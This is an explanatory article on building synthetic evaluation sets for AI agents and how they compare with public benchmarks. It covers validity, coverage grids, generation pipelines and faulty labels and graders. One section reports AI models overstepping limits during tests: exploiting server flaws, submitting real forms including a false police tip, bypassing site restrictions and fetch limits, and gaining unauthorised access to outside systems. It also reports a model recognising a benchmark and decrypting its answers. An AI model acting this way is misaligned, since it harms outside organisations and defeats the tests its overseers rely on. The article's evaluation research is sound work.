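# Synthetic test sets for AI agents: how to design them, and why they cannot replace public benchmarks

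## What is a synthetic agent-evaluation set, and how does it differ from a public benchmark?

A synthetic agent-evaluation set is a collection of tasks written by a language model, a program or a small team to test AI agents, rather than collected from real use. Developers use these sets to check an agent before release, to look for particular kinds of misbehaviour and, more contentiously, to compare models. A public benchmark is a published set of tasks with a shared protocol, which outsiders can inspect and run. A set can be both, because "synthetic" describes where the tasks came from and "public" describes who has access to them.

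### An example: changing an airline booking

An *agent* is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools. For example, a passenger might ask an airline's customer service agent to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent can look up the reservation, search for seats, change the booking, issue a refund or pass the conversation to a human employee. It also has the airline's rules on which fares allow changes.

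Testing an agent on this task requires an environment, a label and a grader as well as the passenger's request. The *environment* is the software, data and tools that the agent can read and change. Here it consists of the reservations database, the flight schedule, the text of the rules, and often a second model that plays the passenger. The *label* states the correct outcome. If the ticket allows changes, the label is a reservation on the Thursday flight with the fare difference charged. If it doesn't, the label is an unchanged reservation and an explanation to the passenger. The *grader*, which may be a test, a program, a model or a person, compares the agent's work with the label. An *item* consists of the instructions, starting state, tools, label and grader.

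The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, time and retries. The *trajectory* is the record of everything the agent wrote and did on the item. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar example to separate the trajectory from the outcome. An agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the closing message will pass an agent that says it booked the flight but didn't.

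The same guide notes that an agent test measures the model and its harness together, so the same model can score differently with other tools or more retries. It also notes that agents vary from one attempt to the next, so developers run each item several times. An agent that handles the booking correctly in 75% of attempts has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of getting three in a row right. Its chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. An airline cares about the first figure because each passenger expects the change to work.

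### When a pass means what it should

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that an item must meet. *Task validity* holds if an agent can pass the item if and only if it has the capability or behaviour under test. *Outcome validity* holds if the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent did the task. The paper illustrates task validity with τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service. Some of its airline items are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that the rules make unchangeable, and the right response is to refuse. An agent that returned nothing passed these items and scored 38% on the airline part, higher than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

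Outcome validity can fail because a grader accepts a wrong result or rejects a good one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark in which agents fix reported software bugs, an incorrect fix can pass because the tests miss some cases. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's writers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure.

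Both conditions apply to individual items, so a set can meet them throughout and still be a poor guide to how well an agent does its work. One reason is poor *coverage*, which is the share of the relevant situations and rules that the items test. If all forty items in the airline's set concern date changes, the set doesn't test how the agent handles a lost refund. Another is poor *fidelity*, which is how closely the synthetic items match real ones in content, tool use and difficulty. Real passengers forget their booking reference, change their minds halfway through and ask about two things at once, so a set without such behavior has less fidelity.

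### Where items come from, and who can see them

An item can come from real use, a human author, a program that fills in a template, or a language model, and often from several of these. The airline might take a real complaint, replace the passenger's name, have a program invent the database around it and have a model write the label. An item is synthetic if a model or a program generated any part of it, so it helps to know which part. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking synthetic test data, distinguishes generating whole trajectories from generating only the inputs and letting an agent act on them in a working environment. A generated trajectory includes tool calls and answers that may themselves be wrong.

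Whether a test set is public is separate from whether it is synthetic. SWE-bench Verified is public and draws on real use, since its items began as issues that programmers filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. If an airline turns last year's conversations into tests and keeps them in-house, the set is real and *private*, meaning that outsiders cannot inspect it. If the airline then has a model write imitations of those conversations, the imitations form a synthetic private set. Publishing them with a protocol would make a synthetic public benchmark.

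An *illustrative* set fits less neatly on this scale. Its items may be fully visible, but its makers chose them to demonstrate a method or a kind of failure rather than to estimate performance. For example, Anthropic's guide includes a coding item about a login flaw with five kinds of grader. Anthropic notes that real coding tests usually need fewer, and that it listed them all to show the range.

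Synthetic tests of language models are older than the current interest in agents. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write 154 sets of test questions, and human raters agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. The items were multiple-choice questions with no tools to call and no environment to keep consistent, so they were far easier to generate and check than an airline's database and rulebook.

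### Why developers build synthetic items

Privacy is often the first reason to use synthetic data. The most realistic tests of a customer-service agent are real conversations, but these contain names, travel plans and payment details. Wang and colleagues cite privacy and commercial secrecy as main reasons developers replace real records with synthetic ones.

Another reason to generate test items is that real cases may not exist yet. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and to turn users' complaints into items as they come in. Before launch, though, a team has only the faults its own people noticed while trying the agent out. Generated items fill the gap, but they reflect their makers' guesses about what customers will ask. In its comparison of methods, Anthropic lists catching problems that synthetic tests miss among the advantages of monitoring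 a live product.

Rare behaviour is also hard to collect, even for a busy product. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a passenger who impersonates a relative to get a refund, collecting a hundred such cases takes about a million conversations. A model can write a hundred in an afternoon. These synthetic items supplement the real ones and are useful because they differ from most of them, whereas a set that replaces private records should resemble those records as closely as possible. An agent may also fail rarely in an ordinary situation, handling a request properly 999 times and badly once. Repeated runs of the same item are far more useful than new items for finding such failures.

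Public benchmarks are also prone to *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Agents that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns BrowseComp, a public benchmark that asks for information that is hard to find online. Its answers had reached the open web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some runs, the model Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers. A model's ability to tell that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. Newly generated items have no answers online until someone publishes them.

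The remaining reason is the danger of testing on live systems. On October 9, 2026 Anthropic published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an account of what its Claude models had done on other people's websites. It sorted the actions into four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
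- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to escape limits in the model's tool for fetching pages

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. Most cases were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the obstacle when it should stop.

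Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police later found the entry in their records, marked as spam. The task was synthetic because a model had written it, but the website was real, so the entry reached the police. Preventing such effects requires an artificial environment as well as generated instructions.

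Even an artificial environment needs to be isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately enabled internet access when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

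### What a public benchmark provides

Finding out which of two models is the better airline agent requires giving both the same test under the same conditions. A public benchmark makes this possible partly by keeping its test items fixed. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers freeze the whole environment at release and avoid resources that change, such as outside websites, because otherwise models tested in March and September would take different tests.

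A public benchmark also supplies a shared protocol. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that details as small as prompt spacing can shift a model's score considerably, and for agents these details also include the tools and the initial state of the files. If two companies each test their own model with their own setup, part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in setup.

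The other benefits of a public benchmark depend on outsiders having access to it. They can rerun it to check the developer's figure, and they can read the items to find errors. Zhu and colleagues, for example, assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found task-validity flaws in seven and outcome-validity flaws in seven. A developer can also freeze a private set and its protocol, but outsiders cannot confirm that it did so or notice a wrong label.

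These benefits can conflict with safety. Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's October report, explains that searching the web for obscure facts is hard to imitate offline. Developers therefore customarily run public web-search benchmarks on the real internet, and anyone who wants comparable scores must do the same. Most of the incidents in the report happened during tests of this kind. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Until it restores that access, it cannot run those benchmarks internally the way its competitors did. Tests on a frozen copy of part of the web would be safer and easier to repeat, but their scores would not be comparable with the earlier ones.

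### Three uses of a test set

Whether these differences matter depends on what the set is for. El Filali and Bedar attribute much of the confusion over benchmarks to people treating different purposes as interchangeable. They distinguish between checking that a change has broken nothing, producing rankings, and scientifically assessing abstract abilities such as reasoning. For synthetic agent sets, a slightly different division is more useful: finding failures, tracking one system over time, and ranking models.

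A synthetic set has to meet the fewest requirements when it is used to find failures. Suppose the airline's agent refunds a non-refundable ticket in one generated conversation. If the item is valid, the airline has learned that its agent can make this mistake, however unusual the conversation. The items do not have to be typical or shared with anyone else.

Tracking one system means running the same items after every change to the model, the prompt or the tools. The change in score matters more here than its level. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a model that drops 20 points on a standard knowledge test after its makers refresh the training data. Anthropic distinguishes sets that start with a low pass rate, which leave room to measure improvement, from regression sets, on which the agent should pass nearly everything. Items can move from the first group to the second once the agent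 passes them reliably. A private synthetic set can track a system well if its owner leaves the items unchanged between runs, or reruns the old version of the system on the edited items.

Ranking is harder, and a little algebra shows why. Write an agent's score on the synthetic set as *p* + *b*, where *p* is the success rate it would have on real requests and *b* is the error that comes from the items being artificial. For one agent before and after a small change, *b* will often be about the same, and it drops out when the developer subtracts one score from the other. For two different models, A and B, the gap between the scores is

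(*p*A − *p*B) + (*b*A − *b*B),

and there is no general reason for the second bracket to be zero. One model may cope better with the tidy, complete requests that generated passengers tend to make, or have more practice with the phrasing of whichever model wrote the items. If A scores 80% and B 76%, a difference of four points in *b* is enough to produce the whole lead. A large *b* does no harm to the ranking if all the models share it, so a synthetic set can be much too easy and still put models in the right order. Testing for that requires a *reference benchmark*, an established benchmark on which the same models have scores, and a measure of *ranking agreement*, how far the two sets put the models in the same order.

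## How are items generated so that they cover the behaviour under test?

A test set can only cover a behaviour that someone has specified. The specification names the behaviour, lists the relevant rules and conditions, and sets out which combinations the items should contain. The simplest specification names only one behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025), for example, describes a tool from Anthropic that takes a behaviour chosen by a researcher, generates scenarios around it, and measures how often and how severely a model shows it. An airline testing whether its booking agent follows company policy has to specify more, because the agent can break each rule separately.

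### A coverage grid

Suppose the airline has eight rules. For each rule, someone can write a request that the agent should carry out and a similar one that it should refuse.

| Rule | The agent should comply | The agent should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Basic economy tickets don't allow changes | Move a standard ticket to Thursday | Move a basic economy ticket to Thursday |
| Only wholly unflown trips qualify for cancellation | Cancel before departure | Cancel the return leg after flying out |
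| Refunds go to the original payment method | Refund the card that paid | Refund a different card |
| The number of passengers on a booking is fixed | Correct a passenger's surname | Remove a passenger |
| Insurance is available only at booking | Insure a trip during booking | Insure last week's booking |
| A booking takes one travel certificate | Accept one certificate and a card | Accept two certificates |
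| All flights in a booking have the same cabin class | Upgrade both flights | Upgrade only the outbound flight |
| Only the account holder may hear booking details | Read out the caller's own itinerary | Read out a spouse's itinerary |

The airline also cares about three types of passenger: one who cooperates, one who leaves out details and one who argues. Crossing 8 rules with 3 types of passenger and 2 correct outcomes gives 48 cells.

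Suppose the airline skips the grid and asks a language model for 50 varied test conversations. If the model chose cells uniformly at random, each cell would have a (47/48)⁵⁰, or about 35%, chance of being missed, so about 17 of the 48 cells would be empty. A language model is unlikely to choose so evenly. If 70% of its items concern the first three rules in the table and 80% have a cooperative passenger, the expected number of empty cells rises to about 27. The five less familiar rules, combined with a forgetful or argumentative passenger, make up 20 cells, and about 17 of those would be empty. The airline might never find out whether its agent gives in to a passenger who argues for a second travel certificate.

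The percentages in this example are invented, but some evidence from software testing suggests that unguided generation leaves gaps. *Generalizing Test Cases for Comprehensive Test Scenario Coverage* (2026) compares a guided method with plain prompting on 989 test scenarios from seven software projects. By one measure, the guided method covered 77% of the scenarios, a reported improvement of 37% over plain prompting.

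The obvious fix is a quota of one item per cell, which uses 48 of the 50 items. A generator can also work from a running tally. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), a system in which an agent learns from tasks it has made up, the prompt lists how often each kind of task has appeared, marks each as under, over or on target, and includes an instruction to favour the kinds that are under target. Another option is to generate far more items than needed and select from them. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) selects 2,200 customer-service tasks from 9,903 candidates. The 200 validation tasks in each domain cover every required piece of knowledge at least three times. The selection also matches how often pairs of these pieces appear together in the official tasks, which quotas on single pieces would not do.

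Full grids grow quickly. If the airline adds four languages, three conversation lengths and a search tool that either works or fails, its grid grows from 48 cells to 1,152. The same problem arises in *STELLAR* (2026), a method for testing applications built on language models, where one of the experimental baselines covers combinations of four features at a time instead of the full matrix. Pairwise testing needs even fewer items. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines a pairwise set as one that contains every combination of two parameter values but not every combination of three or more. Pairwise coverage of the airline's original grid takes 24 items, one for each pairing of a rule with a type of passenger.

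The smaller set has a drawback here, because each of those pairings appears with only one outcome. The set might check that the agent refuses two certificates from an argumentative passenger, but never that it accepts one certificate from the same passenger. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of tests for models that answer questions about images, explains that the guarantee depends on how the tester divides the inputs into factors. If the airline treats the rule and the outcome as one factor with 16 values, pairwise coverage requires all 48 items in the small grid. In the large grid it requires at least 64, still far below 1,152.

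A full grid can still miss failures, because the airline guessed which dimensions matter. *M³-Test* cites earlier work on neural networks in which higher coverage stopped correlating with finding more defects, so it rates a test set by the failures it exposes.

### Why each violation needs a permissible twin

An agent that refuses everything would score 100% on the 24 refusal cells but 50% on the whole grid. It would score zero if the airline counts a pair as passed only when the agent handles both halves correctly.

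The problem also affects agents that are trying to do the job. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen agent systems on customer relationship management (CRM), the software companies use to keep records of customers, orders and complaints. On the 165 tasks that declared a forbidden action or a protected record, the systems avoided the violation in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 66.8%. The paper points out that an agent may not take a forbidden action because the model rejected it, because the model failed to act, or because it never had access to the tool at that point. A permissible twin, in which the rules allow the action, helps to separate these cases. If the agent can issue a refund when the rules allow it, its failure to issue a forbidden one is more likely to be a decision.

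The two items in a pair should differ as little as possible apart from the fact that determines whether the agent should refuse. If every refusal item also had an angry customer and every permissible item a polite one, an agent could pass by reacting to the tone. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) has good examples of closely matched pairs. In one family of tasks, the agent approves refunds. The restricted request exceeds the agent's limit and has no manager's approval, while the permitted one has a named manager's approval. In another family, the agent deletes old files, and the two requests differ in whether a legal hold on a file is still active.

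Matched items also let the grader record two kinds of mistake. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for tool-using agents, distinguishes refusals that the policy justifies from refusals of legitimate, safe actions.

### Templates and programs

The most controllable way to fill a grid is to have a person write a template and a program insert the values. A template for the insurance rule might read "a passenger wants to insure booking X, made N days ago". The program draws a name, a booking number and a value of N, puts the booking into the database, and computes the label from the rule.

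*AGIBenchmark* (2026) has 24 families of synthetic tasks for general-purpose agents. The tasks use fictional people, companies and documents. The benchmark's makers wrote a task card for each family, then built a reference solution, negative controls that should fail, and tests that run offline. They froze each family after an adversarial review and a pilot, so that every agent faced the same items.

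A mistake in a template carries over to every item generated from it. *DelegationBench* (2026) includes a 48-cell grid that crosses 12 templates with two policies and two actions. Models were right 99.7% of the time when the policy required them to ask permission, but only 73.5% of the time when it let them act. Most of this gap came from a flaw in the templates rather than excessive caution. Three templates about sending messages left out the text of the message, so the models had good reason to ask. Without those templates, the gap shrank to 2.0 points.

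Templates also tend to miss what their author didn't foresee, especially interactions between rules. They produce many items with little effort, but a thousand versions of the insurance request with different names are close to one test of the insurance rule and give much less statistical information than a thousand different tasks.

### A graph of rules that occur together

Real requests often involve several rules at once. A passenger who can't change a ticket may ask to cancel it, and then ask where the refund will go. Choosing rules independently would produce many odd conversations. Levi and Kadar (2025), in *IntellAgent*, address this with a graph of the policy. Their open-source system works as follows:

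1. A language model splits the policy document into separate rules and rates the difficulty of each.
2. For every pair of rules, the model gives a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to come up in the same conversation. The rules become the nodes of a graph, and the scores become the weights of its edges.
3. A program draws a total difficulty for the item and a starting rule, with equal chances for every rule. It then moves from rule to rule at random, favouring edges with high weights, until the difficulties add up to the total.
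4. The model writes a scenario around the chosen rules, with symbols in place of names and numbers.
5. The model replaces the symbols with concrete details and adds the matching rows to the database.

If the rule on ticket changes has edges of weight 8 to refunds, 4 to cabin class and 1 to privacy, the walk moves to them with probabilities of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. Levi and Kadar compare this with choosing the next rule uniformly at random, which put unrelated rules together, and with always following the heaviest edge, which produced a cluster of very similar rules.

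The worked example, event 43, comes from an online shop. The walk selected a rule on verifying a customer's identity and a rule against discussing other customers' business. In the resulting scenario, a customer called Emma Jones asks to change her address, then asks about her husband's recent order, claiming to have his permission, and then returns to the address. The system created accounts for both spouses and an order for the husband, but it left the symbol "A2" in the finished scenario where Emma's new address should be, so the simulated customer would have to make one up.

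Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 such events for each of τ-bench's airline and retail environments, which originally had 50 and 115 tasks. Starting the walk from every rule equally often keeps the rarer rules from disappearing, but this balance is not guaranteed in later steps. The method also does not deliberately produce permissible twins or a quota of argumentative customers.

The weights are a further weakness, because Levi and Kadar want the combinations of rules to follow real-world patterns but take the weights from a language model's estimates of what customers are likely to ask. They suggest deriving the weights from a small number of real conversations in future. A policy graph also tends to miss problems that the policy document doesn't mention, such as a tool timing out, because the graph is built from that document.

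### Tasks built from business workflows

Items can also be derived from the work that agents are meant to do. Banerjee and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built 555 tasks in nine business domains. Some derive from five customer relationship management (CRM) applications developed with practitioners, and others adapt 22 families of workflows from a public collection. Each workflow specifies a person with a goal, the information needed to reach it, a stopping condition, and the effects that the agent should and should not cause. From these specifications, the team built environments with synthetic records and working tools, tasks with checks, and reference agents. They confirmed that the tools needed for every task exist and that a reference solution reaches the required state from a fresh start.

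This method works well for producing long, connected tasks in which a mistake has consequences. In one trajectory, the agent took the right kinds of action and sent the customer a correct reply, but it had run a $15.50 checkout twice. Only the check on the final records caught the error, because they showed that the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

Its coverage depends on which workflows the team had available. The tasks carry 36 capability tags, but there are 125 tasks in customer support and only 18 in sales, where one changed result moves the sales score by more than five points. Customer support was also the hardest domain, with an average success rate of 56%, so the overall score depends partly on how many of those tasks the team included. A company with a different mix of work would have to reweight the domains, and any workflow absent from the source applications would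 be missing.

### Pipelines that plan, write, check and revise

The methods described so far need a person to write templates, a policy or a set of workflows. Some recent systems leave more of this work to language models, with a separate agent for each stage. These agents build the test and need not be the models being tested.

*BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) uses four agents to generate and grade test items. A planning agent proposes the parameters, such as the number of people in a meeting, and the constraints, such as its length. A generation agent writes code that samples values for these and turns each sample into a prompt. A verification agent checks that the prompt is clear, complete, consistent and feasible, and an evaluation agent writes the grader. Developers can edit the plan at each stage. Butt and colleagues used the system to make 2,000 scheduling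 problems and 2,000 long writing tasks, none of which involved tools.

Because code does the sampling, the plan controls the distribution, much as a grid does, but the filter can undo some of that control. Only 73% of the writing tasks passed the feasibility check, partly because the generator tended to combine contradictory demands about the position and order of content. Butt and colleagues sensibly excluded every item that failed a check, but such exclusions remove some combinations of constraints more often than others, so a grid that was full before filtering may have gaps afterwards. The filter was also fallible, as the model's feasibility verdicts on 50 writing tasks agreed with those of human annotators 76% of the time. A team that filters its items should recount the cells at the end and generate replacements.

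*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchHarness, which adapts existing datasets to a new purpose. A planner breaks the user's request into subtasks, finds datasets that could support each one, and assigns quotas. If a dataset can't fill its quota, the planner changes the allocation or returns to the design stage. An executor then writes, reviews and repairs the items. The team built 16 sets of 200 questions about text, images and audio. When they removed the design stage and treated the request as a single task, the share of submitted items that passed the final review fell from 72% to 47.5% on a set about artworks, and from 87% to 32% on a set about whether an audio question is answerable. The items are questions rather than tasks in an environment, but the results suggest that much of the quality comes from dividing up the behaviour before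 writing the items. The approach tends to miss behaviours for which no suitable dataset exists.

AutoBenchmark (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, in *Aligning Autoresearch*) builds research problems for agents, each with its own files, software and grader. One agent proposes ten tasks, solver agents attempt them, and a reviewing model judges whether the tasks are valid, correct, feasible and useful. The proposer then revises the best accepted version, for ten rounds.

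The reviews caught faults that scores alone could not reveal. In one case, supposedly neutral evidence files contained the answers. In another, the tasks were textbook programming bugs that the solvers had probably memorised. Both faults just made the tasks look easy. But when the system chose its own subject, it produced a set on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0. A one-sentence statement of what to test helped only a little on one of the two subjects the team compared. A detailed specification with hand-picked sources helped much more on both. For replies to peer reviewers, it lowered the score of Muse Spark 1.1, which had also written the tasks, from 84.4 to 43.5. Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

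### Measuring coverage once the items exist

However a team generates its items, it can check the finished items against the policy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), a study from IBM Research, offers four measures that require neither a reference benchmark nor any runs of the agents under test. All four use a language model as the judge.

Two of the measures rate consistency from 1 to 10. One rates how well the expected behaviour fits the task description, and the other rates how well it complies with the policy. The team used low policy scores to find real errors, such as a label that required the agent to offer insurance after booking, which the policy forbids. The third measure is the average number of rules that the user's requests violate per task. The fourth is violation coverage, the share of rules that at least *K* tasks violate, with *K* = 3 in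 the study.

With one item in every cell, the airline set has three refusal items for each rule, one per type of passenger, so its violation coverage is 8/8. Coverage for the 50 freely generated items would average about 0.47, given the skew assumed earlier. The measure doesn't count permissible items, so deleting all 24 of them from the first set would leave its coverage at 8/8. Koren and colleagues agree that a good set needs such items. They count violations because almost every task touches most of the rules, so counting relevant rules would give nearly full coverage for any benchmark.

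To test the measures on benchmarks of different quality, the team ran IntellAgent with five models in its main generating stages: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters. Each produced 100 airline tasks and 95 retail tasks, 975 in all. The older model GPT-4o handled the final construction every time, because the weaker models couldn't complete it reliably. The team assumed that the first two models would write the best benchmarks, the two larger Llamas the next best, and the smallest Llama the worst. This ranking predicts which benchmark should score higher in eight pairs, and the ordering score is the share of those predictions that hold. Across the four measures and three judges, it averaged 1.0 for airline and 0.92 for retail. A random ordering of the five benchmarks would satisfy all eight predictions only one time in 30.

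The scores also fell when the team deliberately introduced errors. As the team swapped the expected behaviours of 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the tasks, the score for fit with the description fell at each step. The other three scores fell sharply when the team judged airline tasks by the retail policy and retail tasks by the airline policy.

One of the paper's authors also rated 50 tasks by hand. The team compared these ratings with the judges' scores using Kendall's τ-b, which is 1 if two raters put all the tasks in the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.32 to 0.67. Agreement was highest on the number of violations and lower on the two consistency scores, which require more judgement. A rater from outside the team might well agree less with the judges, since the author already knew how the team understood the criteria.

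τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench that people wrote and corrected by hand, scored surprisingly low. On its 50 airline tasks, the two judges gave average scores of 3.50 and 4.54 for fit with the description and 5.28 and 3.80 for compliance with the policy, roughly the same as for the benchmarks generated by the two smallest Llama models. Koren and colleagues explain that the expected behaviour in τ³-bench usually states only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. The policy measure takes off points for each required step that the label omits, so a short label scores badly even when it is correct. A team that used this measure to choose between outcome-only and step-by-step labels would therefore favour the longer ones.

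Violation coverage was also low, at 0.31 and 0.46, and tasks averaged only 0.38 to 0.60 violations each, against 1.5 to 2.3 in the strongest synthetic sets. The gap in violations per task is a real difference in content, although more violations make a set harder, not necessarily better. The coverage figures are harder to compare, because larger sets reach a fixed *K* more easily. If 4% of tasks violate a given rule, the chance of at least three violations of it is 77% in a set of 100 tasks but only 32% in a set of 50.

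*BTS-AgentBench* (2026) reports that the main score of τ³-bench's airline part directly checks only 17.9% of the requirements that its tasks impose. Two test cases that differed only in whether the agent verified a customer's membership both received full marks. Items that exercise a rule add little coverage if the grader doesn't check whether the agent followed it.

### Do stronger models write better items?

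The ordering scores depend on the assumption that a more capable generator writes a better benchmark. Koren and colleagues regard the human ratings as support for it, but the 50 tasks came from all five generators. Much of the agreement could come from telling a 1-billion-parameter model's tasks from GPT-5.4's, which few people would find difficult. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged their own tasks. Self-preference can't fully explain the scores, since Gemini 2 Flash, a third judge that wrote none of the tasks, had a perfect ordering score for airline and 0.88 for retail.

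BenchHarness allows a closer test, because Xiong and colleagues used some of the same models both to answer questions and to build sets. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on all seven image sets. But the items it built matched the intended task less well, scoring 86.3 against 94.5 for artworks, 85.4 against 89.2 for audio and 86.6 against 88.6 for misleading scenes. Gemini scored higher than DeepSeek on the validity of the answers for artworks and lower for the other two. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best builder on nearly every measure and was also one of the two judges.

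So the assumption is reasonable when models are far apart, but unreliable when they are close competitors. The process used to generate items can matter as much as the model. On the artwork set, DeepSeek with the full pipeline scored 94.5 for matching the task, compared with 89.2 for GPT-6.1 Sol working alone. Similarly, in AutoBenchmark, the same generator produced much harder tasks when a person told it precisely what to build.

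### Aiming at a level of difficulty

Items that every model passes, or every model fails, don't help to compare models. A team can set the difficulty of items before it runs anything. IntellAgent adds up the difficulty ratings of the rules in an item. Butt and colleagues measured the difficulty of scheduling problems by how few of the available time slots satisfy all the constraints. Banerjee and colleagues had task writers label their own tasks easy, medium or hard. All sixteen systems scored 5 to 27 points lower on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

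The alternative is to run some models and keep the items that they fail. This finds hard items quickly, but it can badly distort a comparison. Suppose models A and B each pass 70 of 100 candidate items, and their failures are unrelated. B will pass about 21 of the 30 items that A failed. If a team keeps only those 30, A scores 0% and B scores about 70%, although the two are equally good. The actual distortion would be smaller, because real models share many weaknesses and A would pass some of the items on a rerun if some of its failures were due to chance, but it would still favour B.

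BenchHarness has an optional stage that studies one model's errors and uses them to guide new items. AutoBenchmark also relies on a particular model, keeping the accepted version on which Muse Spark scores lowest. To check whether the items were hard only for the models in the loop, Li and colleagues tested each version on an outside model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. On the set about replies to reviewers, Nemotron's score fell from 81 with brief human direction to 39.1 with detailed direction, so the added difficulty was not specific to the models in the loop.

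That doesn't make the set fair to all of them. With brief direction, Muse Spark scored 84.4 and Claude Opus 5, another outsider, scored 83.1, but with detailed direction they scored 43.5 and 65.9. The experiment can't show whether Claude is better at the harder tasks or the loop found tasks that are unusually hard for Muse Spark. A team comparing models can avoid this ambiguity by setting the difficulty by design, or by using models it leaves out of the comparison to select items.

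## How can the labels and the graders be trusted?

An item that every model fails may be very hard, or its label may be wrong. A team that keeps only the items that models fail will therefore collect faulty items along with difficult ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found this pattern in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents. Language models examined 2,001 of the tasks and judged that the tests in 55% of them would reject a valid solution. In the original collection, the share was 74% among tasks the model under study had never solved and 20% among those it had sometimes solved. To check these verdicts, the researchers repaired some tasks by stating the missing requirement. The model then passed each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same.

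Human reviewers found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The audit didn't cover the other 362 problems, which may also have faults.

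### What a label can consist of

Labels for agents take several forms, and many items combine two or more.

| Form of label | Example for the airline agent | A common fault |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The database shows the passenger on the Thursday flight | An idle agent passes if the right outcome is an unchanged database |
| Reference tool calls | Look up the booking, search for seats, change the flight | The agent takes another valid route |
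| Tests | A script recalculates the fare and compares it with the charge | The script misses a case, or checks something the task never mentioned |
| Rubric | "Explains clearly why the ticket can't change" | Two graders read the same line differently |
| Forbidden actions | No refund to a different card | The agent gets the same effect through actions that aren't on the list |

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: A Validity Audit of Tool-Calling Evaluation* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026; not the IBM study with the same main title), three experts reviewed 496 trajectories from four families of benchmarks and disagreed with the grader on 92 of them (18.5%). In one trajectory from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without making the return. The grader passed the agent because the database hadn't changed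 and nothing in the label required the return.

Another τ²-bench item had the opposite error. A customer was cancelling two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 and left the database in the right state. The grader failed the agent because the label required the figure 1628, which included the two reservations being cancelled.

A label made of reference tool calls is stricter still. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the item's writer didn't foresee. But some steps matter even though they don't change the database, such as the airline's agent checking who is calling before it reads out an itinerary. The label can require that step and leave the rest of the route open.

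Tests for code are often too strict in some places and too weak in others. In one problem described by OpenAI, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. A second problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three although only one is in the description. Zhu and colleagues describe a weak test from the charting library seaborn. The fix had to handle missing values in two columns, but the test only covered rows in which both values were missing. An agent's patch passed even though it raises an error when the columns have different numbers of missing values.

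### Policies with more than one defensible reading

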